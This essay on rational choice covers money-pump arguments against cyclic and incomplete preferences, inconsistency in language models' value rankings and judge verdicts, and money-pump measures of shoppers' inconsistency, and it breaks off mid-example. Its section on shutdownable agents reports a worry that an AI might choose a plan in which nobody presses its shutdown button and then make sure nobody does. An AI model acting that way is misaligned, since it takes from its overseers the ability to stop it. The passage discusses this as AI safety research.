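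The researchers first found that random noise around one ranking can't explain the inconsistencies. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers looked only at choices with the same wording and order. A mixture of several transitive rankings often predicted the choices better. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was about 2.6 for the human answers.

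Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the incompatible values of the many people whose writing and feedback were used to train a model. That is plausible for the runaway car, but OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five rankings for the populations of cities, where only one order is correct. Some of a model's extra rankings may therefore reflect mistakes rather than conflicting values.

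Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures, which fit only 13 of their 60 sets. But their test was stricter because it required the probabilities to fit a mixture exactly, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for some random choices and asked only which model predicted best.

### Models as judges, and the effect of reasoning first

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. There were generally more cycles when the models compared were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more cycles throughout, which the researchers attribute to bias deciding the verdict when a judge can't tell the answers apart. *ELSPR* reports that the choice among six prompt templates made little difference.

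*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that judges of long answers had cycle rates of 4.7% (GPT-4o), 12.2% (Llama 4) and 15.3% (Gemini 2.5). Tossing coins would produce cycles in a quarter of trios, so these judges are much more consistent than chance, but the worst would still often leave a developer without a clear winner. Some of the cycles are probably errors, since they are most common where the differences are small, but a single verdict on each pair isn't enough to tell how many.

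*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when judges reasoned before giving a verdict on a pair, their verdicts were more accurate but formed more cycles. A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle but is often wrong. A judge that reasons about each pair may reject one answer because it contains an error and another because it misses the point, and so decide different pairs on different grounds, like the buyer who compared cars on a different quality each time. The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

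Comparing answers by their average ratings avoids cycles, whether or not the judge reasons first, just as giving each job offer a single score did for the accountant.

It is still unclear whether reasoning would make models more consistent when they choose between values. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models because they could read the probabilities only before any deliberation began. Their results therefore describe the models' immediate answers. GPT-5.2 might rank the seven principles more consistently or less consistently if it first wrote out its reasons.

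## Money pumps against cyclic preferences

Strong, stable cycles seem to be rare in practice, but an agent with one can lose money because of it. The accountant prefers the bank (A) to the hospital (B), the hospital to the theatre (C), and the theatre to the bank, so A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Suppose she has accepted the bank's offer, and a recruiter charges her £100 for each switch to another job.

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Her reasons | Total cost so far |
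|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bank | theatre | commute, interest | £100 |
| 2 | theatre | hospital | salary, commute | £200 |
| 3 | hospital | bank | salary, interest | £300 |

She now has the job she started with and is £300 poorer, and the recruiter can begin again. This standard pump rests on four assumptions:

- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- The fee is too small to change them.
- She decides on each trade only by her current preference between the two jobs.
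- She doesn't foresee the later offers.

The second assumption is usually easy to meet, since someone who prefers one job to another should be willing to pay at least a little for it. The accountant would pay a great deal, because she counts reasons and ignores their size. Suppose she subtracts the fees from her first year's salary. Her reasons for the first switch don't include salary, so she makes it at any price. Each of the other two switches raises her salary by £10,000, so she accepts any fee below that. At £9,900 a switch, one round costs her £29,700, almost half of what the bank pays.

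### An agent that looks ahead

The last assumption weakens the argument most. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality, so *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. But the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that an agent who foresees the loss can refuse one of the trades.

An agent who uses backward induction works out what she would do at the last choice, then uses that prediction to decide the choice before it, and so on back to the first. At the third trade, the accountant would pay to move from the hospital to the bank, so accepting the second would leave her back at the bank and £300 poorer. She would rather have the theatre job and be £100 poorer, so she would refuse the second trade. She accepts the first because she prefers the theatre job to the bank job even after paying £100,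 and she then stops trading and loses no more money.

For some years this seemed to settle the matter, but Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that works against backward induction. The recruiter now makes three offers whatever happens, and repeats any offer that the accountant refuses. Where she ends up depends only on how many trades she makes:

| Number of trades | Result |
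|---|---|
| 0 | bank |
| 1 | theatre, minus £100 |
| 2 | hospital, minus £200 |
| 3 | bank, minus £300 |

She prefers each result to the one in the row above. She therefore trades at the last offer, however many trades she has already made. At the second offer, she knows she will trade at the last one, so she is choosing between one more trade and two more. She prefers the result of two, so she trades. At the first offer, she is choosing between two trades and three, and she trades again. Refusing doesn't end the series, because the recruiter will come back with the same offer.

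This reasoning requires her to trust that she would choose rationally even after a mistake. According to backward induction, refusing the first offer would be irrational. So if she did refuse it, she would have some reason to doubt that her later choices would be rational, and she therefore can't be sure where refusing would lead.

### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a pump in which accepting any offer ends the series. The accountant again starts with the bank job:

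```
Offer 1: pay £100 to keep the bank job
├─ accept → bank, minus £100
└─ refuse → Offer 2: swap the bank for the hospital, free
            ├─ accept → hospital
            └─ refuse → Offer 3: swap the bank for the theatre, free
                        ├─ accept → theatre
                        └─ refuse → bank
```

The tree can be solved from the bottom up:

1. At offer 3, she prefers the theatre to the bank, so she would accept.
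2. At offer 2, refusing would therefore lead to the theatre. She prefers the hospital, so she would accept.
3. At offer 1, refusing would therefore lead to the hospital. She prefers the bank minus £100, so she pays.

She could have kept the bank job for nothing by refusing three times.

The defence of this solution assumes only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to do so, as long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose that refusing offer 1 could be rational. Then she would still trust herself at offer 2. If refusing offer 2 could also be rational, she would expect to take the theatre at offer 3. But she prefers the hospital to the theatre, so refusing offer 2 is irrational, and she would take the hospital. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to a job that she likes less than the bank minus £100, so refusing it can't be rational. The argument doesn't depend on what she would do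 after an irrational choice.

The loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that small price differences never change the recruiter's preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the tree by repeating the cycle many times, with each offer costing a cent more than the next. In their example, the first offer costs just over a million dollars, and backward induction still leads her to accept it.

This pump fails against an agent with no foresight. If the accountant treats each offer as the only one, she refuses to pay £100 for a job she already has, refuses the hospital, and takes the theatre for free. The standard pump, by contrast, works only if she doesn't look ahead. Rabinowicz's version works in both cases, so a recruiter who doesn't know whether she looks ahead should use that one.

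Some pumps don't need backward induction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss one by Tom Dougherty, in which the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It swaps its A for a C, then a C for a B, and finally pays a small amount to swap a B for an A. The agent prefers to make each swap whatever it does about the others, so it doesn't need to predict its own choices. But this works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many it already has, so the pump wouldn't work with the accountant's three full-time jobs.

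### Sticking to a plan

In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different defence, called resolute choice. A resolute agent looks at everything it could end up with, picks an acceptable outcome, and follows the plan that leads there. In the last pump, the accountant could end up with any of the three jobs for free, or with the bank job minus £100. She can rule out the last outcome, because the bank job for free is better. If she finds all three jobs acceptable, she can plan to refuse every offer and keep the bank job.

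Resolute choice requires the agent to have an acceptable option in the full menu. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if she has such an option and vicious if she doesn't. An agent with a vicious cycle can't justify any plan, so resolute choice doesn't help her.

Even with a benign cycle, the accountant has a problem at offer 3. The chance to pay £100 has gone, and she can have the theatre for free. She prefers the theatre to the bank, but her plan requires her to refuse it. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might stick to such a plan, and rejects them all as replies to the pump.

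| Account | How she sticks to the plan | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | she acts against her preference | it is irrational to choose what she likes less, all things considered |
| Revision | adopting the plan changes her preferences | if she has to drop the cycle to be safe, the cycle was at fault |
| Constraint | adopting the plan makes her unable to deviate | she can still deviate, and if she couldn't, she would face a different decision |
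| Second-order | a separate preference for steadfastness overrides the others | anything she cares about already belongs in her ordinary preferences |
| Fine-grained | she cares about keeping her plan, or about not being pumped | a past plan or a lost opportunity gives her no reason to refuse the theatre now |
| Conservative | she keeps the plan unless she prefers to deviate | she does prefer to deviate |

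A defender of the first account can say that the plan saves money, since someone who reliably keeps plans gets the bank for free and someone who doesn't pays £100. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but it isn't a reason to follow it at offer 3. By then the alternative to the plan is the theatre for free, which the accountant prefers. This seems right to me if she is sure she will never deal with the recruiter again. If she expects more offers, a reputation for keeping her plans may be worth more to her than the theatre, but then she is no longer choosing only between two jobs.

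McClennen's own account is closest to revision, because he thinks that adopting a plan changes what the agent later judges worth choosing. Gustafsson objects that adopting such a plan is an extra option, which the original decision tree doesn't contain. Rabinowicz disagrees, arguing that a resolute agent still has to decide at each offer whether to stick to the plan, so the tree is the same. Rabinowicz seems to have the better argument here, but Gustafsson's main objection still stands. An agent that avoids losing money by dropping a cyclic preference hasn't defended that preference.

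Rabinowicz also doubts that rationality requires resolute choice. Suppose a couple share their savings. She prefers a cottage to a hotel and a hotel to a campsite, while he prefers a campsite to a cottage. A travel agent can charge her to switch from the hotel to the cottage, charge him to switch from the cottage to the campsite, and charge her again to switch back to the hotel. The couple are back where they started with less money, although neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks that a person who can't control her later choices may be in a similar position, and that self-control over time is desirable but not a requirement of rationality.

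### When an argument against trading prevails

An agent that chooses by arguments might not need a plan, because "This series leaves me where I began, but poorer" is itself an argument against trading. The accountant can add this circle argument to her framework. It can stop a trade only if it is true of that trade and survives the arguments for making it.

In the standard pump, the circle argument applies to the third trade, which takes her back to the bank. This argument conflicts with the one for trading, which is that the bank has a better salary and more interesting work than the hospital. Under Amgoud and Vesic's scheme, the circle argument prevails if it is the stronger of the two. If she can't compare the two arguments, grounded semantics accepts neither, and she keeps the rest of her money only if she stays where she is when undecided.

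If she refuses only the third trade because of the argument, though, she has already paid £200 to move from the bank to the hospital, a job she likes less. She has to look ahead to benefit from the argument. If she knows that she will refuse the third trade, she can predict that the first two will leave her at the hospital and £200 poorer. She prefers the bank, so she refuses the first trade, as Schick suggested.

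The circle argument works less well when the recruiter asks for money at the start. The argument applies to offer 1, since paying would leave her with the same job and £100 less. But it doesn't apply to offers 2 and 3, which are free and lead to different jobs, so she will still expect to take the hospital if she refuses to pay. If the circle argument prevails at offer 1 and nothing else changes, she avoids the pump and saves £100, but she ends up at the hospital when she would rather have paid and kept the bank.

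To keep the bank for free, she needs an argument that also works at offer 3, where she would otherwise take the theatre. She could argue that her comparisons go round in a circle, so winning on two counts out of three isn't a good enough reason to switch. This is an objection to the way she derived her preferences. If she accepts it, she no longer has an accepted argument for preferring the theatre to the bank.

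Alternatively, she can leave the argument for the hospital in her framework after refusing the job. The ring of three then leaves her undecided at offer 3, as before, and she keeps the bank if she declines the offer. She can also predict this at offer 1, so she has no reason to pay.

We can tell whether she has given up her cyclic preference or only refuses to act on it by asking what she would do in a single choice between the bank and the theatre, with no other offers before or after. This test fits Rabinowicz's definition of preference, on which she prefers the theatre if it alone would be worth choosing from those two options. If she has accepted the argument against counting reasons, the theatre's two-to-one win no longer moves her, and the preference is gone. If she merely kept the hospital in view during the series, she would now take the theatre. She would then still have the cyclic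 preference and only refuse to act on it when the hospital is in her framework.

Gustafsson would count the first response as a success for the money-pump argument, since people who revise their preferences to avoid a pump seem to have learned from it. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, likewise distinguishes avoiding exploitation from resolving the irrationality behind it, and argues that an agent can do only the first even in a newer, synchronic version of the pump that was meant to rule this out.

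The second response lets her keep both her preferences and her money, but it violates what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. At offer 3 the accountant can no longer get the hospital job, yet the argument for it stops her from taking the theatre job. This is a sensible precaution if the hospital might advertise again, but if the job has gone for good, it is hard to see why it should still count against the theatre.

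### How much money shoppers could lose

Economists have used the pump to measure inconsistency in real purchases. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give a simple example with two goods, which we can call tea and cake:

| | Price of tea | Price of cake | Shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 tea, 2 cakes | £5 | £4 |
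| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 2 teas, 1 cake | £5 | £4 |

Each week the shopper chose the more expensive of two baskets. A trader could buy the cheaper basket for £4 each week and sell the shopper the other for £5. Over the two weeks the trader would buy and sell the same amounts of tea and cake and make a profit of £2.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this idea into an index. Suppose a shopper bought basket xₖ at prices pₖ, and the baskets x₁ to xₙ form a cycle in which the shopper could have afforded the next basket each time, and at least once for less money. Then:

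MPI = Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ

Here pₖ · xₖ is the cost of basket xₖ at prices pₖ, and xₙ₊₁ is x₁. The numerator is the trader's profit and the denominator is the shopper's total spending. In the example, the index is 2/10, or 20%.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households in a large city in the American Midwest. They found cycles in the purchases of 396 households, but most were mild. The index was typically about 6% of a household's spending on food, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month. Households that were poorer, older, less educated or smaller had more severe cycles.

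No trader actually took this money, and a trader could have done so only by knowing in advance what each household would buy. The cycles also don't show that any household had cyclic preferences at a single moment, since its tastes could have changed over the two years. Errors in the recorded prices could also produce a cycle. Echenique and colleagues tested for this and couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. Their test is lenient by design, because it compares the trader's profit with an upper limit on what price errors could explain, so the result is only weak evidence that the households were consistent.

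An index of this kind also depends on which trades it allows. In another of Lanier and colleagues' examples, a shopper buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost £1, and two of each when both cost £2. A trader who swaps the baskets loses £2 the first time and gains £4 the second, so the shopper loses £2 overall. But the shopper may just want more of these goods at Christmas. If the trader isn't allowed to lose money in any round, this pump disappears, while the one with tea and cake remains. Echenique and colleagues' index has the same restriction built in, and they found no sign that violations were worse between peak and off-peak seasons.

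Lanier and colleagues also show that, without the restriction, the most money a trader could take equals the least the shopper must have overspent to reach the same total utility, whichever well-behaved utility function we attribute to the shopper. They prove a matching result for the restricted version and show that a simple linear program can calculate the amount.

The average index over all of a household's cycles is much harder to compute. With 26 observations per household, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at short ones. In a comment also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that finding the exact mean or median is computationally hard and therefore impractical for large data sets.

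Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the average by sampling. Each random ordering of a household's n purchases generates a manageable batch of (n − 1)² cycles. Short cycles turn up too often, but Kader knows exactly how often each length appears and can weight the cycles to correct for this. The estimate approaches the true average as the number of orderings grows. For the 396 households, it gives a mean of 6.07%, against 6.10% from cycles of up to four purchases, so leaving out the longer cycles had made almost no difference.

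## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

The woman who can't decide between law and the clarinet has a gap in her preferences but no cycle. She prefers the better-paid legal job (A+) to the ordinary one (A), and she can't compare the clarinet job (B) with either. Suppose she has accepted the better-paid legal job, and a recruiter proposes two swaps:

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Her preference |
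|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | better-paid law (A+) | clarinet (B) | none |
| 2 | clarinet (B) | ordinary law (A) | none |

If she makes both trades, she ends up with a job she likes less than the one she started with. Neither trade goes against her preferences, so both are permissible, but she could just as well refuse either.

This makes the pump weaker than the one against cycles. The accountant preferred each new job to the last, so her recruiter could rely on her to keep paying. Here the recruiter can't rely on the woman to make the second trade. If she stops after the first, the recruiter has only exchanged a clarinet job for a legal one and may not have made a profit. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to take every step, and non-forcing if rationality permits every step but doesn't require them all. Gustafsson agrees that non-forcing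 pumps are implausible as schemes for exploitation.

Someone with transitive preferences who was indifferent between the clarinet and the better-paid legal job would refuse the second trade, because she would prefer the clarinet to ordinary law. Mandler (2009) makes the general point in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* that trades between options an agent is indifferent between never lead to an inferior outcome, while trades between options it can't compare may do so. An agent's behaviour in a one-off choice doesn't show which of the two attitudes it has.

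### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that rational preferences must be complete. The argument begins with the two trades, and assumes that the woman knows about both offers in advance:

1. If she makes both trades, she ends up with ordinary law when she could have kept better-paid law for free. That is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
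3. The second choice isn't irrational. By then the better-paid job has gone, and she has no preference between the two that remain.
4. So the first choice is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first trade is therefore irrational even if she would go on to keep the clarinet.

This gives her a precautionary rule to reject a course of action if it might turn out worse than the alternative and couldn't turn out better. The rule protects her from the two trades because she refuses the first one.

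But Gustafsson then designed a pump that uses the precaution against her, and in this one she has to pay. Suppose she starts with a legal job, and the fees below are too small to make law and the clarinet comparable:

```
Offer 1: pay £100 to keep the legal job
├─ accept → law, minus £100
└─ refuse → Offer 2: pay £200 to keep the legal job
            ├─ accept → law, minus £200
            └─ refuse → Offer 3: swap law for the clarinet, free
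                        ├─ accept → clarinet
                        └─ refuse → Offer 4: swap law for the clarinet, £100
                                    ├─ accept → clarinet, minus £100
                                    └─ refuse → law
```

She reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, she can't compare the two outcomes, so she might choose either.
2. At offer 3, refusing might leave her with the clarinet minus £100, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the clarinet for free. By precaution, she would accept.
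3. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between law minus £200 and the clarinet. She can't compare these either, so she might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with law minus £200, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to law minus £100. By precaution, she pays.

She could have kept the legal job without paying anything by refusing four times. As with the money pump against cyclic preferences, an exploiter could extend the scheme so that she pays a large sum at the start.

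The argument also assumes that gaps are symmetrical. If she still can't compare law with the clarinet when law carries a small fee, there must also be some fee on the clarinet that leaves her unable to compare them. This is plausible for careers, since whatever makes the comparison hard should also keep a small difference on either side from settling it.

The precaution is harder to accept, because if the woman is certain that she would never swap the clarinet for ordinary law, the first trade seems to carry no risk. Gustafsson considers someone certain of her own tie-breaking rule and replies that the argument for precaution does not depend on what she expects to do. Her certainty would matter only if it were irrational to break the rule at the second trade, which would contradict step 3. That step relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still available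 count.

Completeness in Gustafsson's sense doesn't require an opinion about every possible pair of options. A calculator doesn't store every sum, but it can work out any sum someone enters. Likewise, an agent that ranks options by arguments could have complete preferences about jobs it has never considered, as long as its method would rank them if it compared them. The woman violates completeness because she has compared the options and still has no ranking.

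Part of the case for transitivity also depends on this argument. An agent might rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but be unable to compare A with C. These preferences are intransitive but not cyclic, and Gustafsson rules them out by appealing to completeness. An earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), argued that money pumps fail to establish transitivity if rational preferences may be incomplete.

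### Keeping what one already has

The simplest defence is to keep what one has unless offered something strictly better. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, defends agents that follow this rule. The woman would then refuse the clarinet and keep her better-paid legal job. She would also refuse all four offers in Gustafsson's pump and keep the legal job without paying anything.

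Her choices would still look cyclic to an economist who treated every choice as a preference. If she started with the clarinet, she would keep it when offered better-paid law. If she started with ordinary law, she would keep that when offered the clarinet. And she would always choose better-paid law over ordinary law. But no recruiter could exploit this apparent cycle, because she switches only to options she prefers to what she has.

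This caution can make her miss a better job. Suppose she has the ordinary legal job, and the recruiter offers her the clarinet job, adding that anyone who takes it may then swap it for better-paid law. She refuses the clarinet job because it isn't better than the one she has, and so misses the raise. She hasn't lost anything she had, but she would have been better off making both swaps.

### Remembering what one has turned down

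In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a different policy, never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. In the central case, the woman may swap better-paid law for the clarinet, but she can't then accept ordinary law, because she has already turned down better-paid law. She ends up with either better-paid law or the clarinet, and has no reason to regret either.

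A rule that considers only past choices doesn't secure the raise in the other case, because she hasn't turned anything down yet when the recruiter first offers the clarinet. Thornley's later version, the Caprice Rule, applies to whole sequences of trades. An agent following it rules out a sequence if another available one leads to a result that is at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent then chooses freely among the remaining sequences. The rule excludes staying in ordinary law, because she could take the clarinet and then swap it for better-paid law. So she takes the clarinet and then decides whether to keep it.

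The same rule protects her from Gustafsson's four-offer pump. The comparison rules out every outcome except law for free and the clarinet for free. She refuses the first two offers. If she also refuses the free clarinet, she won't pay £100 for it at offer 4. Because she can foresee this at offer 1, refusing no longer exposes her to a loss, and she has no reason to pay as a precaution.

| Policy | Offered the clarinet, then a worse legal job | Offered the clarinet, then a better legal job | Gustafsson's four offers |
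|---|---|---|---|
| At each offer, choose anything that isn't worse | may end up with the worse job | may miss the better job | may pay £100 for the clarinet after refusing it for free |
| Precaution | keeps her legal job | better legal job or clarinet | pays £100 |
| Keep the status quo | keeps her legal job | misses the better job | law, free |
| Caprice Rule | keeps her legal job or takes the clarinet | better legal job or clarinet | law or clarinet, free |

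### When the protection is guaranteed

Three examples don't show that such a rule always works, but Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that a closely related rule does under stated conditions. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it.

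Under the rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first finds which of the plans it can still carry out are acceptable by its preferences. It then discards any that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. It repeats this at each choice. In the central case, a woman who has taken the clarinet finds both the clarinet and ordinary law acceptable, but she discards ordinary law because it was worse than better-paid law when she started.

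The rule always leaves her something to choose. If she began with a plan that no available plan beat, she can always carry on with it, because the plans available later are a subset of the original ones and so none of them can beat it.

The main condition is that the agent's preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good as" in which one step is a strict preference. This is weaker than transitivity, and it excludes the accountant. Petersen obtained these results for such agents:

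- If there is no uncertainty, no forcing pump works on them even if they never look ahead.
- If they plan ahead with the rule and there is no uncertainty, they always reach an outcome that no available outcome beats.
- The same holds for plans when chance events intervene, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- If they predict their own later choices by backward induction and use the rule throughout, even that restriction is unnecessary.

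The first result doesn't contradict Gustafsson, whose money pump forces only an agent that accepts the principle of precaution. An agent that looks at one offer at a time would refuse to pay £100 for a job it already has.

The second step of the rule is essential. Petersen also shows that an agent that uses backward induction can still end up with an inferior outcome if it applies only the first step, even when it breaks ties in favour of the plan that looked best at the outset.

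### Letting the past decide

Imagine two women who both have the clarinet job. One gave up a better-paid law job for it, while the other was never offered a job in law. A recruiter now offers each of them the ordinary law job. Thornley's rule requires only the first to refuse, although both women have the same options and the same preferences.

Gustafsson considers this a mistake because, once the better-paid job has gone, having turned it down is a sunk cost that should not affect later choices. The rule violates decision-tree separability.

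The usual complaint about sunk costs, though, is that they make people act against their current preferences, as when someone goes to the theatre only because they have already bought the ticket. The woman who keeps the clarinet does not do this, because she doesn't prefer ordinary law. As Petersen stresses, the rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, and only settles choices that those preferences leave open.

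The woman differs from the accountant in the same way. The accountant preferred to deviate from her plan, but the woman has no preference for deviating from hers, so Gustafsson's objection to the conservative version of resolute choice doesn't apply to her.

This defence shows only that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every sure loss by following the rule, without giving up anything it prefers. It doesn't show that the agent would be irrational to ignore the rule, and an agent that ignores it may suffer a sure loss.

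### Acting as if the gap had closed

Once the woman has turned down better-paid law, she always chooses the clarinet over ordinary law, as if she preferred it. Over many choices, the rule might fill in her missing preferences one by one, until she behaved like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

Petersen's first reply is that predictable behaviour isn't the same as a preference. A hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. If it heads for the hay, an observer can predict after a few steps that it will end up there, but the mule didn't prefer hay to water when it set off. Likewise, if the woman started again, she might keep the better-paid legal job this time.

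The reply works less well for offers the agent didn't foresee. Suppose the woman took the clarinet believing that this was her last choice, and the recruiter then offers her ordinary law. She had no plan for this offer, but if she extends the rule to it, she has to refuse. Her past choice has then removed an option that her preferences would otherwise permit.

Petersen proved limits on how far the rule can close gaps in her preferences when the only surprises are new choices rather than new chance events. If the surprises only rearrange outcomes she already knew were available, the rule closes no gaps. If they bring in new outcomes and her preferences are transitive, she can still choose freely among any options that are incomparable with one another and that no other option beats. The rule can stop her from taking an inferior legal job, but it can't make her prefer the best legal job to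 the best musical one.

A further result sets a lower bound on this freedom when options can be sorted into classes such that the agent can compare any two in the same class and none in different classes. The agent then always keeps a free choice among at least as many options as there are classes. But the woman's careers can't be sorted this way. She can compare ordinary law with a legal job that pays enormously well, and she prefers that job to the clarinet, but she can't compare ordinary law with the clarinet. The gaps that the small-improvement test reveals often have this structure, in which case the bound doesn't apply, though the result about undominated options still does.

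### Whether the agent would gain by completing its preferences

Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences with the example of an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. The agent never trades, so nobody can exploit it. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdraw this defence in *Why Not Subagents?* and argue that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy by the agent's own standards.

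They picture the agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. The woman can be such a committee, with one member for each end of her range of weights. Suppose she has the ordinary legal job. A recruiter offers her the clarinet job, and there is a 90% chance that she can then swap it for better-paid law. With the scores from the earlier table, her plans have these expected totals:

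| Plan | Income at 40% | Income at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in ordinary law | 50 | 60 |
| Take the clarinet, then better-paid law if possible | 53 | 61.5 |
| Take the clarinet and keep it | 62 | 48 |

The member who cares more about income vetoes the clarinet, because she scores it 48 and ordinary law 60. So the committee stays in ordinary law, although the second plan is better for both members. Both would gain by agreeing to drop the veto. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make such agreements with themselves, and that these agreements will complete their preferences.

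In a comment on the post, Thornley accepts that the veto rule leads to dominated strategies but points out that it is the only rule Wentworth and Lorell consider. An agent that compares whole plans rejects the first plan. It still has no preference between the other two, because each is better on one weighting, so it avoids the loss without completing its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell are right that, whichever plan the woman picks, an outsider can account for her choice with a single utility function. Someone who always gave income 60% of the weight would choose the second plan, and someone who always gave it 40% would choose the third. The same is true of any agent that can also randomise between its plans, because every undominated plan then maximises some weighted average of the agent's utility functions.

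But she doesn't have to adopt one of those functions to avoid exploitation. If the orchestra offered her a slightly better clarinet, both plans would remain permissible for her, whereas a woman with complete preferences who had been indifferent between the plans would now have a reason to choose the orchestra.

Wentworth argues in the discussion of Petersen's post that the rule merely moves the completion to the start, since the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had the complete preferences that fit it. Petersen answers that an agent following the rule has nothing to gain from further commitment, because no other available sequence of actions is better by its own standards. This answer is enough for the question of exploitation, because an agent that acts on one complete ranking for the length of a plan is no easier to pump than one that always has that ranking.

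### Agents that accept being shut down

The dispute matters more for an AI safety proposal that depends on agents' preferences staying incomplete. Thornley suggests building agents that have no preference between courses of events in which people shut them down at different times. They would have ordinary preferences between courses of events with the same shutdown time, so they could still be useful. But they wouldn't care how likely an early shutdown was, so they wouldn't spend resources on preventing or causing one.

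Wentworth worries that such an agent might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then make sure that nobody does. Petersen replies that the proposal doesn't let the agent choose arbitrarily between having the button pressed and not pressed. Further conditions govern how it chooses under uncertainty, and the gap in its preferences is there to make those conditions possible. At the time, Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it met all of Thornley's conditions and also followed the rule.

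Two papers have since developed the proposal. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) concerns training, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* followed in September 2025. Petersen's theorems remove one objection to the approach, that agents with gaps in their preferences must pursue dominated strategies. They don't establish that training will produce an agent with the right gaps, or that the gaps will last if the agent keeps discovering new options.

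### What an argument-based agent has to remember

To follow the rule, an agent needs a record of the options it has turned down, including those it could have reached only through a trade it refused. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it can keep the record short by dropping any option that is worse than another on the list, because whatever is worse than ordinary law is also worse than better-paid law.

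An agent that chooses by arguments can keep this record in its argumentation framework. Suppose a tenant can have the hill flat with £10 off the rent, the hill flat at full rent, or the river flat. The argument for the hill flat is stronger with the discount than without it, and the tenant can't compare either version with the argument for the river flat. If the tenant swaps the discounted hill flat for the river flat and then deletes every argument about the discounted option, the two remaining arguments attack each other. Both remaining options are then negotiable under preferred semantics and Amgoud and Vesic's statuses, so the tenant may move to the hill flat at full rent.

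If the tenant keeps the argument for the discounted flat, that argument defeats the one for the same flat at full rent. The argument for the river flat can answer both arguments for the hill, so the river flat remains negotiable, but the full-rent flat is rejected and the tenant stays by the river. The accountant protected herself from her recruiter in a similar way, by still taking the hospital's offer into account, but she had to pass up a job she preferred, whereas the tenant gives up nothing.

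The agent must also remember its reasons, because a list of rejected options doesn't show how they compare with a new one. And it must record whether it found two options equally good or couldn't compare them. If it treats every unresolved comparison as a tie, it may trade as freely as Mandler's indifferent agent, but without the same protection.

Even a perfect record doesn't protect an agent whose preferences change between trades. Suppose the woman has swapped better-paid law for the clarinet, and then hears that the orchestra is about to close. She now prefers ordinary law to the clarinet, but both are worse than better-paid law. Thornley's original rule, taken literally, leaves her with no permissible choice. Petersen's rule lets her take ordinary law, because it starts from what she finds acceptable now. She then has a worse job than she began with. The theorems don't exclude this,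 because they assume her preferences stay the same.

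## Exploiting an agent by changing the arguments it has in view

The woman with the clarinet job ended up worse off because she heard news between two trades. A trader who controls what news an agent hears can cause this kind of loss on purpose, even if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive at every moment.

### A pump that needs no cycle

Suppose the tenant lives in the hill flat because of its short walk to work, which is worth £75 a month to her. A broker charges £50 for each move. The broker tells her that the river flat is £100 a month cheaper, and waits until she has moved before telling her about the heating.

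| What the broker mentions | What she accepts | What she does | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | the short walk | stays on the hill | £0 |
| the lower rent | the saving | moves to the river | £50 |
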